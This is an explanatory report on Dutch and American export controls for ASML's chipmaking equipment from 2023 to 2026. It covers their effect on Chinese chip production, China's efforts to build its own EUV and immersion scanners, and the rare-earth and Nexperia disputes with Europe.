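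In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), Klever said she had made the decision "for reasons of security". According to her order, the older machines could also help make advanced chips for military use. A month later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024), she attributed the change to growing insight into what the machines could do, but did not say what the government had learned since Schreinemacher described the two countries' analyses as different. When asked about American pressure and any promises in return, she cited confidentiality and said that the Netherlands ultimately decides on its own export controls.

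### The American rules of December 2024

BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign equipment that depended on American technology. On 2 December 2024 it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which for the first time extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chipmaking equipment. It did so in two ways:

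- One new rule covers the more sensitive equipment, including the newest immersion machines, going to any buyer in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- The other covers a wider range of equipment, including the older immersion machines, if a specially marked company on the Entity List is involved. BIS gave this mark, called Footnote 5, to companies that make advanced chips or could help China to do so.

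Chip plants commonly use American tools, so BIS told exporters to treat a single chip in a machine as a warning sign that the new rules apply. It also set the de minimis threshold at zero for covered equipment that contains an American chip.

On the same day, BIS added more Chinese fabs to the Entity List and addressed companies that run an advanced plant next to an ordinary one. If a covered passage or other physical connection lets wafers move between the two buildings, BIS treats both as advanced unless the exporter can show that the second is not.

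Without exemptions, the new rules would have required American licenses for almost every ASML machine going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted most exports from the 33 countries listed in its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. They include the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS explained that these countries' governments belong to international export-control bodies and have the legal power to control the important equipment. It did not require each of them to control every machine, and several, such as Iceland and Luxembourg, make hardly any. South Korea belongs to the same bodies, so membership alone does not explain the list. The Dutch and Japanese governments had also shown that they would use their powers.

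The exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from as well as on who sells it. ASML still needs an American licence to ship an NXT:1980i from Taiwan or Singapore to a Footnote 5 company. It also needs one to transfer such a machine between Chinese users if the new user is a Footnote 5 company. Moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the fab that originally ordered it does not count as a transfer.

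On the day the United States announced a longer list of restricted fabs, ASML (2024) said the list did not automatically affect its immersion machines. Exports to those fabs would be affected if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment. ASML kept its 2025 sales forecast.

### The Dutch additions of January 2025

The American rules had also added measurement equipment and software to the list of controlled products. Six weeks later, on 15 January 2025, the Dutch government published additions of its own in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). They took effect on 1 April and cover, among other things:

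- inspection machines for 300 mm wafers that find defects of 21 nm or less, using short-wavelength light or electron beams of specified kinds;
- machines that measure overlay or focus to within 0.5 nm, if they are built into the equipment that applies and develops photoresist or can switch wavelength within 25 milliseconds;
- computational lithography software for DUV masks, which predicts how a pattern will print and corrects the mask in advance;
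- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1 per cent;
- further deposition and cleaning machines.

After each exposure, the fab measures how far the new pattern has shifted and corrects the scanner for the next wafers. A fab with very good measurement can therefore make up for some of an older scanner's poorer overlay. The limit on upgrades is so strict that almost any useful improvement in speed needs a licence. For a machine that processes 275 wafers an hour, a 1 per cent gain is fewer than three more wafers.

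In the order, the Dutch government gives the latest technological insights as its reason and does not mention the United States. The timing and the choice of products suggest that it was again matching American controls, probably after talks that began before December. Companies had two and a half months to prepare, compared with one day in September 2024. The quick start in 2024 had suited ASML because a Dutch licence was replacing an American one, but most of the 2025 additions were new restrictions.

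### One machine at three dates

Suppose ASML sells an NXT:1980i, shipped from Veldhoven, to a Chinese-owned fab that makes 14 nm logic chips. Controlled American parts make up 10 per cent of the machine's value, and the fab has had a Footnote 5 designation on the US Entity List since December 2024.

In July 2023 ASML did not need a licence to ship its NXT:1980i immersion machine to an advanced chip fab in China. The American rules of 2022 required a licence for any item subject to US law that went to such a fab, but the machine's US content, at 10 per cent, was below the threshold that would have made it subject to US law. The US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) did not yet cover chipmaking equipment, and the EU control list did not yet cover immersion machines. The Dutch order did not take effect until September, and its overlay limit of 1.50 nm excluded the NXT:1980i anyway. American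 citizens at ASML did need a US licence to help with the delivery.

In March 2024 ASML needs a licence from BIS to sell this machine. The machine's overlay falls within the range covered by the American rule, the buyer makes advanced-node chips and the Netherlands does not control this model, so its 10 per cent American content is more than enough to require one. BIS normally refuses applications for a Chinese-owned fab of this kind. The Dutch government has no say in the sale, even if it considers the risk acceptable.

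In July 2025 ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship the machine. The zero threshold no longer applies because the model is on the Dutch list. The machine contains chips, so it falls within the new US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not require a licence when a Dutch company ships it from the Netherlands. The Dutch minister weighs the machine, the declared use and the buyer. The American listing of the fab may influence the decision but does not bind the minister.

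| NXT:1980i from Veldhoven | July 2023 | March 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for the advanced fab | No, American share below 25% | Yes, threshold is zero | No, the Netherlands controls the model |
| Dutch licence for the advanced fab | No, order not yet in force | No, overlay above 1.50 nm | Yes, limit is now 2.40 nm |
| Licence for a Chinese fab making only 28 nm chips | None | None | Dutch |

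### The right to license and its price

The United States offered its allies a bargain in these rules. An ally that adopts a control close to the American one keeps the right to decide on its own companies' exports. If it does not, BIS may decide instead. Once BIS had set its threshold at zero, the NXT:1980i would be controlled in advanced Chinese fabs whatever the Dutch did, and they could choose only who would issue the licences. Adopting the control cost ASML little and returned the decision to the Dutch government, although the Dutch now had to answer to China for a restriction in their own name.

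The Netherlands arguably kept its sovereignty. Its minister can approve sales that BIS would refuse and block sales to ordinary fabs that the American rule does not cover. The Dutch assess applications case by case, whereas BIS presumes denial for advanced Chinese fabs. ASML can also talk to a government that has an interest in its success. Klever told parliament that security was decisive but that officials also considered fair competition and clarity for companies.

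The opposing reading is that the Netherlands kept licensing authority in name only. BIS chose the band, and the Dutch adopted it to the second decimal place after a minister had told parliament that their own analysis was different. If the Dutch repealed their control, the American one would apply again at once. It would probably also return if they granted many licences that BIS would have refused, because BIS writes the list of exempt countries and can change it without their consent.

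The record of individual decisions would help settle this, but the Dutch government does not comment on individual licences. The evidence on the list of controlled machines supports the second reading, because there is no sign that the Dutch would have added the older models in 2024 without the American rule. The Dutch have real discretion over individual sales, although they have reason to use it cautiously. They also declined to copy important parts of the American system, including its list of fabs and its restrictions on servicing.

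### Servicing

Controls on new sales do not cover the immersion machines already in Chinese fabs, whose overlay gets worse without servicing. The October 2022 rules restricted American companies' servicing in advanced Chinese fabs, and BIS clarified in 2023 that servicing includes installation. The December 2024 rules created an exception for some ordinary fabs on the Entity List, but exporters cannot use it to maintain the sensitive machines those fabs already have.

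Klever explained to parliament in October 2024 that the Dutch government controls servicing through the export of specially designed parts, software and technology. The rules do not cover the service work itself. Her September order extended these controls to the older machines, so ASML has since needed a licence to send a specially designed part for an NXT:1980i to China. She was answering a question about a Bloomberg report that the government might not renew ASML's licences for spare parts, and she said that a licence requirement did not mean the government would stop granting licences.

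Whether servicing a scanner requires a licence depends on the parts and software the engineer brings. An ASML engineer based in Shanghai can probably replace a standard pump and recalibrate a scanner using its installed software without a licence. ASML must apply to the Dutch government for a specially designed part from Veldhoven, and to BIS for one from San Diego.

BIS widened the difference between US and allied companies in November 2023, when it exempted Americans working for firms based in allied countries from the ban on supporting advanced Chinese fabs. The ban had made it hard for them to do their jobs. An American engineer at ASML can now do work in such a fab that Lam Research could not offer without a licence, because Lam's parts, software and technical data fall under US law. Japanese companies can also keep servicing their machines there.

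American equipment makers therefore lose income that their competitors keep, and the advanced fabs keep their most important machines running. One argument for leaving the engineers in place is that if they left, foreign governments would know less about what the machines were making. Manufacturers usually have staff on site at Chinese fabs, and BIS cited this as one reason it could expect to detect equipment being diverted to prohibited uses.

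Dutch and American rules still differed in June 2026, when Sjoerdsma warned in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) that the MATCH Act, then before the US Congress, could require licences for maintaining machines already delivered. He also said that the EU regulation requires Dutch export controls to treat all countries alike and judge each application on its merits. The Dutch government could require licences for more kinds of servicing under those conditions, but it would have difficulty copying an American rule that names China and makes refusal the default.

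## What the controls changed in Chinese chipmaking, 2022–2026

ASML's scanners are a chokepoint only if Chinese chipmakers produce fewer or worse chips without them and cannot soon find a replacement. In late 2026, no Chinese fab uses an EUV machine in production, and China's AI chips are well behind the best foreign ones. But Chinese fabs own several hundred immersion machines, more than half of them bought after the Dutch controls of September 2023, and use some to make AI processors.

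### The buying surge

While governments negotiated over controls, Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they could still get. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2022, according to the Hindustan Times, and for 41 per cent in 2024, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Tom's Hardware). System sales cover only machines, while total sales also include servicing and upgrades. The table adds figures from *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (Caixin, 2026) and *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

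| Period | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | |
| 2023 | 29% | |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | |
| 2026, ASML's forecast | about 20% | about 20% |

The rise began in 2023, when China's share of ASML's sales went from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 46 per cent in the third. (Caixin calls its 2023 figures shares of revenue, but they are probably shares of system sales, as its 2025 figure is.) The jump came between the understanding of January 2023 and the start of the Dutch controls. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed the jump in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to purchases ahead of the restrictions. Part of it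 also came from ASML's backlog of older orders. A backlog can explain one strong year more easily than three, so stockpiling was probably the larger cause by 2024.

The US House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that state-owned companies provided most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and that these companies' share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue had more than doubled since 2022. The committee wanted tighter controls, but its finding fits the timing of the purchases, since a company with state money can buy machines before it needs them.

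China's share of ASML's system sales has fallen more sharply since 2024 than its purchases have. In 2025 China accounted for 33 per cent of system sales of about €24.5 billion, or €8.1 billion. For 2026 ASML forecasts total sales of €44–45 billion. In October it still expected China to account for about 20 per cent of them, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, gave about the same share for system sales. If servicing again brings in about a quarter of the total, system sales will be around €33 billion, of which a fifth is €6.7 billion. China's share would then have fallen by two fifths from 2025, but its spending on machines by only about a sixth. The rest of the fall in share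 would come from growth in ASML's sales elsewhere.

### How many machines China has

The usual estimate is that China has at least 340 immersion machines. It comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a research group in Washington, which counted 343 that Chinese chipmakers imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding those at foreign-owned fabs in China. About 270 are of the NXT:1980i type, 28 are newer models that the Dutch have restricted since 2023, and 45 are older.

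ASML publishes the number of immersion machines it sells worldwide and each country's share of system sales by value, but not the number it sells to each country, so analysts have to estimate that from other figures. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) assumed that Chinese buyers got 70 per cent of the 129 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, or about 90. CTS also gives 90 for 2024, and 89 for 2025. It estimates that China spent more than $13 billion on these 179 machines, or about $73 million each.

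ASML's accounts allow a rough check of the count. China bought €8.1 billion (about $9.6 billion) of systems in 2025. If 89 immersion machines cost $6.5 billion, the remaining $3.1 billion would have gone to dry scanners and inspection tools, which is plausible. The count could still be far off. It also doesn't show how many machines are running, and Tom's Hardware notes that buyers can also find the NXT:1980Di, a version of the same model, second-hand.

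Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence for every NXT:1980i it exports to China. If CTS is right, the Dutch government licensed about as many of these machines in 2025 as China had bought in 2024, when ordinary Chinese fabs could buy them without a licence for most of the year. The licence requirement may have affected which fabs received the machines, but it apparently did little to reduce the total.

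China also seems to have more immersion machines than its AI chip production can currently use. According to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 processors a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, if the fab has all the other equipment it needs. A rough calculation supports this. Each Ascend 910C contains two large chips. A wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size a scanner can expose, and at a yield of 40 per cent, 24 of them work, enough for 12 processors. So 100,000 processors take about 8,300 wafers. At 34 exposures per wafer, that is about 283,000 exposures, or about an eighth of the 2.4 million a year that Fedasiuk and Torres give as one machine's theoretical maximum.

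Ten machines could therefore print a million such processors a year. Most of China's immersion machines make other products, including 28 nm chips for cars and consumer electronics. China produces about two thirds of the world's supply of those chips. A state-directed company could switch some of the machines to AI chips, but each switch would reduce output of other products.

### Advanced chips without EUV

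SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022. It has no EUV machine, so it prints the finest layers by multiple patterning. A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures for the dozen or so most demanding layers. They estimate that Chinese fabs use immersion scanners for one and a half to two times as many hours per wafer as TSMC does.

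The extra steps also ruin more chips. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that the yield is about 40 per cent, against the usual 80. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC's 7 nm process has about twice as many defects per area as TSMC's. Larger chips have more defects each and so lower yields, so both estimates may be right if the 40 per cent refers to large chips such as AI processors. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−d), where d is the average number of defects per chip, so doubling the defects squares the yield. That would reduce a yield of 80 per cent only to 64, but it would reduce the yield of a larger chip, on which TSMC gets 63 per cent, to 40.

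For SMIC's 5 nm process, Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 per cent and costs 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's. If the extra cost is per wafer, a working chip costs SMIC 2.8 to 3 times as much as it costs TSMC if SMIC's yield is half of TSMC's, and 5.6 to 6 times as much if it is a quarter. A private company would abandon such a process. SMIC continues because Huawei cannot buy these chips from TSMC and the Chinese state wants them.

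David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. One reason is overlay, the precision with which a chip's layers line up. The NXT:1980i aligns layers from different machines to within 2.5 nm, which is 13 per cent of a 19 nm gap but 25 per cent of a 10 nm one. SMIC has also fallen further behind TSMC. In 2022 it was about four years behind, since TSMC had begun 7 nm production in 2018. SMIC's newest process, N+3, is still of the 7 nm class according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), while TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. Others count N+3 as a 5 nm process, which would shorten the gap by two years.

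Chinese companies have found some ways around these limits. Fabs including SMIC's have improved the overlay of their installed ASML machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the Financial Times. Huawei shortens the paths that signals take inside its chips, a method it calls Logic Folding. The company expects to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, iXBT reports in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), but no outside test supports that forecast yet. Huawei also connects up to 100,000 weaker processors in one cluster. This uses more electricity, which China can supply more easily than better chips.

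### Huawei's output and the remaining gap

Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025. Most of them contained chips that TSMC had made before American rules cut off the supply, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, so the figure overstates what SMIC could produce. In 2026 Huawei has had to rely much more on Chinese fabs. It aims to produce about 750,000 units of its Ascend 950PR, which SMIC makes on N+3, and expects revenue from AI processors to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. Orders exceed what it can make. The 2026 figures are targets and forecasts, and Huawei has not published how many processors it has delivered.

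Nvidia, the American market leader, has lost practically all its AI chip sales in China. Buyers there have few alternatives to Huawei's processors, so the orders also do not show that they prefer them. Huawei's products still trail Nvidia's, and leading Chinese AI companies depend largely on Nvidia chips to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. In September 2026, according to the same report, Huawei decided to bring forward its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of the current 950DT in a single data centre.

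Fedasiuk and Torres estimate China's capacity at only 1 to 2 per cent of the US-led chip industry's. Their estimate is more credible because they favour much stricter controls and had no reason to make the existing ones look effective. They also expect the gap to narrow faster than American officials had assumed.

SMIC wants to make 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm within about two years, five times its earlier output, and 500,000 a month by 2030. At 34 immersion exposures per wafer, the first target would take 17 machines running nonstop, or about 34 at half that rate. The 2030 target would take about 85 machines running nonstop, or 170 at half that rate, and 170 is most of the NXT:1980i machines in China. A ban on further sales of immersion machines would do little to limit China's output of AI chips in the next year or two, but it could limit it by the end of the decade. So far,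 the lack of EUV has lowered the quality and raised the cost of Chinese AI chips far more than the controls on immersion machines have reduced their number.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had until then expected China to need many years to get that far.

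The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and research institutes. Former ASML engineers did much of the work, some of them under false names. Recruitment campaigns since 2019 have offered foreign-trained specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to reproduce them while cameras record each step. One source told Reuters that the project would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff.

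The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines that the project bought second-hand, and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Intermediary companies hide who the buyer is. Chinese engineers can learn from these parts, but they cannot equip a series of machines this way, because few old parts are available and ASML's contracts forbid its main suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else.

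Optics are the main technical problem. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which is developing a substitute for Zeiss's mirrors, brought EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025. One source told Reuters that the institute still lags behind Zeiss in accuracy. The builders made the machine much larger than ASML's partly to get more light from it.

China's government wants working chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). Neither date refers to mass production. ASML took 17 or 18 years to go from its first working prototype to commercial use, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

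*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, estimates when China could make 5 nm chips on a commercial scale with its own EUV machines. It compares the Shenzhen prototype with the machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of serious EUV work in each place, gives 2038 to 2044.

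ASML is only one case, and China's path will differ. Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, can learn from ASML's former staff, have state money and may get more help from AI than ASML did. But their suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf had, and their chipmakers are weaker partners than TSMC was. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to have EUV machines by 2030, but not ones ready for commercial use.

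News since then has mostly concerned the light source. In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded on research at Tsinghua University, exhibited a prototype that it says has 90 per cent Chinese components. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, and expects commercial production in three to five years, according to iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by another method.

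Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may publicise EUV prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that controls are futile. He says China announced an immersion-era scanner a few years ago, but he has not heard of any fab using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to state-funded projects that need to show results. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years.

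### Chinese immersion scanners

Chinese companies are closer to replacing immersion machines. In 2025 SMIC began testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with ties to Huawei. In July 2026 DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had delivered its first five. Aishengna has taken over engineers from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older state-backed scanner maker, and plans about 20 machines for 2027. ASML's market value fell by roughly $44 billion on the news.

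The contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are to test the machines on their production lines. The scanner reportedly prints 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multiple patterning, but Aishengna has not disclosed the scanner's speed or overlay accuracy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the earlier Yuliangsheng design resembles an ASML model from 2008. Five machines are less than 4 per cent of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML sells in a year.

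The machines also depend on foreign parts. Late deliveries from Japan have held output to about five machines in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may come from dismantled ASML machines, in which case each Chinese scanner built this way reduces the stock of Dutch ones. James reports that Chinese firms make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist for immersion machines. The AI Futures Project, applying its method to immersion machines, expects Chinese ones to make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

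### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

Outside lithography, Chinese equipment makers have grown quickly. Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. China's semiconductor industry association gives a higher figure, 35 per cent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The association may count different products, and the government's 30 per cent target may have encouraged it to report a high figure.

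| Equipment | Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese fabs' purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
| All equipment | 35% |

Most of the 18 per cent in lithography is machines for packaging and older chips, which do not compete with ASML's immersion scanners. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6 billion in all of 2020, and is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Even so, in March 2026 the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC, together with a co-founder of SMIC, described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

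### Slowing China or speeding up its substitutes

Critics of the controls argue that the restrictions gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing how they perform on thousands of production wafers, and Chinese fabs had little reason to help with this while they could buy better foreign tools. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Two years later SMIC was testing one. The growth in domestic market share after 2022 fits this account, as does Fouquet's remark in October 2026 that losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation", though he said they still had a very long way to go. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes analysts who see no risk to ASML's dominance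 unless the United States intervenes.

The critics add that lost sales weaken the companies the controls are meant to keep ahead. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. This revenue helps fund research. The loss matters less to ASML while customers elsewhere want more machines than it can build, but that demand may not last.

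Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign machines. Its Made in China 2025 plan, from 2015, called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and domestic EUV before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the priority on lithography to a national science plan of the 2000s. SMEE had worked on scanners since 2002 without selling an advanced one in quantity. On this view, China lacked the ability to make the machines, and more motivation would not quickly change that. Supporters can also argue that China would probably have protected its toolmakers anyway, so unrestricted sales might only have given its fabs better machines in the meantime.

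The controls have affected parts of the industry differently. In etching and deposition, Chinese firms already had usable products, and a captive market probably helped them grow faster. In lithography, they lacked the optics and other parts. The EUV ban has kept Chinese fabs without EUV machines for seven years, and China is still years from making its own. The case for controls on immersion machines is weaker because China had bought so many before those controls took effect. The controls have given Chinese fabs a reason to test domestic scanners but have not yet left them short of machines. Supporters answer that SMIC will need all of those machines if it meets its 2030 targets. TrendForce reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the older immersion machines a more pressing concern than the EUV prototype, because China could use them on a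 large scale to narrow the gap in computing power.

Buyers' choices would help distinguish the two explanations. Chinese makers of ordinary 28 nm chips can still buy ASML's scanners under Dutch licences. If they buy Aishengna's in quantity anyway, the Chinese machines are good enough to compete without the controls. If only SMIC and other restricted companies buy them, the controls are creating the market. The rule that new fabs buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers complicates this test, since a fab may choose a domestic scanner to meet its quota. The rule would also distort a comparison of growth between domestic tools that face foreign competition and those that do not, but figures from before it took effect at the end of 2025 would be less affected.

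The forecasters also disagree about dates, and the next few years will partly settle that disagreement. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and for a first exposed wafer from the Shenzhen EUV prototype before 2028. The AI Futures Project puts most weight on how many domestic scanners chipmakers use in production. The origin of the lenses also matters, because a fab equipped with Chinese scanners that use salvaged Zeiss optics would still depend on Germany.

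## Pressure on Europe from China and the United States, 2025–2026

Chinese fabs still need European scanners, but European factories need Chinese materials and components, and European exporters need American customers. In 2025 China and the United States each used Europe's dependence on them to put pressure on it. In 2026 China also issued decrees aimed at companies that obey foreign sanctions.

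### Rare earths

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and for magnets made with them. The rule applied to every destination, so it also affected European companies that had no part in the tariff dispute. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so most buyers had no other supplier.

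A licence requirement delays deliveries even when officials intend to approve them, because nothing can ship while an application is pending. The effect took about two months to reach European factories. In early June the car suppliers' association CLEPA reported that several production lines had stopped and that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of its members' applications. ASML, which had prepared, avoided serious trouble.

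On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to foreign-made goods, as the United States had done for chip equipment. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), a company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of its value, or if it was made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The usual American de minimis threshold is 25 per cent. If Chinese officials had applied their rule to complete scanners, an immersion machine worth $73 million would have crossed the threshold with just over $73,000 of Chinese material, and ASML might have needed a Chinese licence to deliver it to TSMC or Intel. China also planned to examine each application individually if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, which would have shown Chinese officials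 which companies were buying which goods.

Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent duty on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reported. He met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and on 7 November China suspended the October rules for a year, including the rule on foreign-made goods that had been due to take effect in December. In return the United States lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. It also suspended for a year a rule of 29 September that had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China had therefore obtained a concession on export controls within a month, using a measure that had barely begun to apply.

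Europe benefited from the suspension, but the truce is between Washington and Beijing. In November 2026 they extended it by only two months. In early December the Chinese controls stood as follows:

| Chinese measure | Destinations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, though exporters still need licences |
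| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | All | In force |
| Wider rare-earth, battery and diamond controls, October 2025 | All | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China introduced its ban on exporting gallium and the other materials shortly after the American chip rules of December 2024, and most observers saw it as retaliation. The materials are used in semiconductors and weapons.

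The White House said after Busan that China would issue general licences, which would in effect remove the April controls. China had not confirmed this at the time, as 段 pointed out in *美中稀土戰暫停*. Supplies have not fully recovered. In the first half of 2026, Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were about 20 per cent below their 2022–2024 average, according to 24tv.ua's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026). American officials were still complaining about Chinese deliveries when they agreed to the extension.

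### Nexperia

The American rule on subsidiaries also played a part in the Dutch government's dispute with China over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple, cheap chips such as diodes and transistors. Cars use hundreds of these chips. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the rule of 29 September 2025 would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

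A day later the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to take powers to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government said it wanted to stop the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, from moving production and knowledge to China. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and placed Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to escape the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. The court found separate grounds for concern about the company's management, but the timing suggests that the American rule at least made the matter more urgent.

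On 4 October China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips. It could do this even though the Dutch government controlled the company's head office, because much of Nexperia's production ends at a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts up wafers processed in Europe and packages the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

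Jacobs describes in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* how the block affected carmakers almost at once. Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico before the end of October. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test and approve a replacement before using it. They also keep small stocks, so a missing part worth a few cents can stop the assembly of a car.

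China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November. On 19 November, 46 days after the block began, the Dutch minister suspended the government's order. China had won a concession from the government, but the court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

Meanwhile, the company split in practice. Its European management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, citing unpaid bills, and set out to move most production to other countries. Nexperia China found other wafers and by March 2026 had announced that it was making its own chips. According to The Business Times' *Europe and China’s feud over chips is reaching a breaking point*, the Dutch side was investing about $300 million to expand other plants. Wingtech's chairwoman said the Dutch side aimed to have 90 per cent of capacity outside China by mid-2026.

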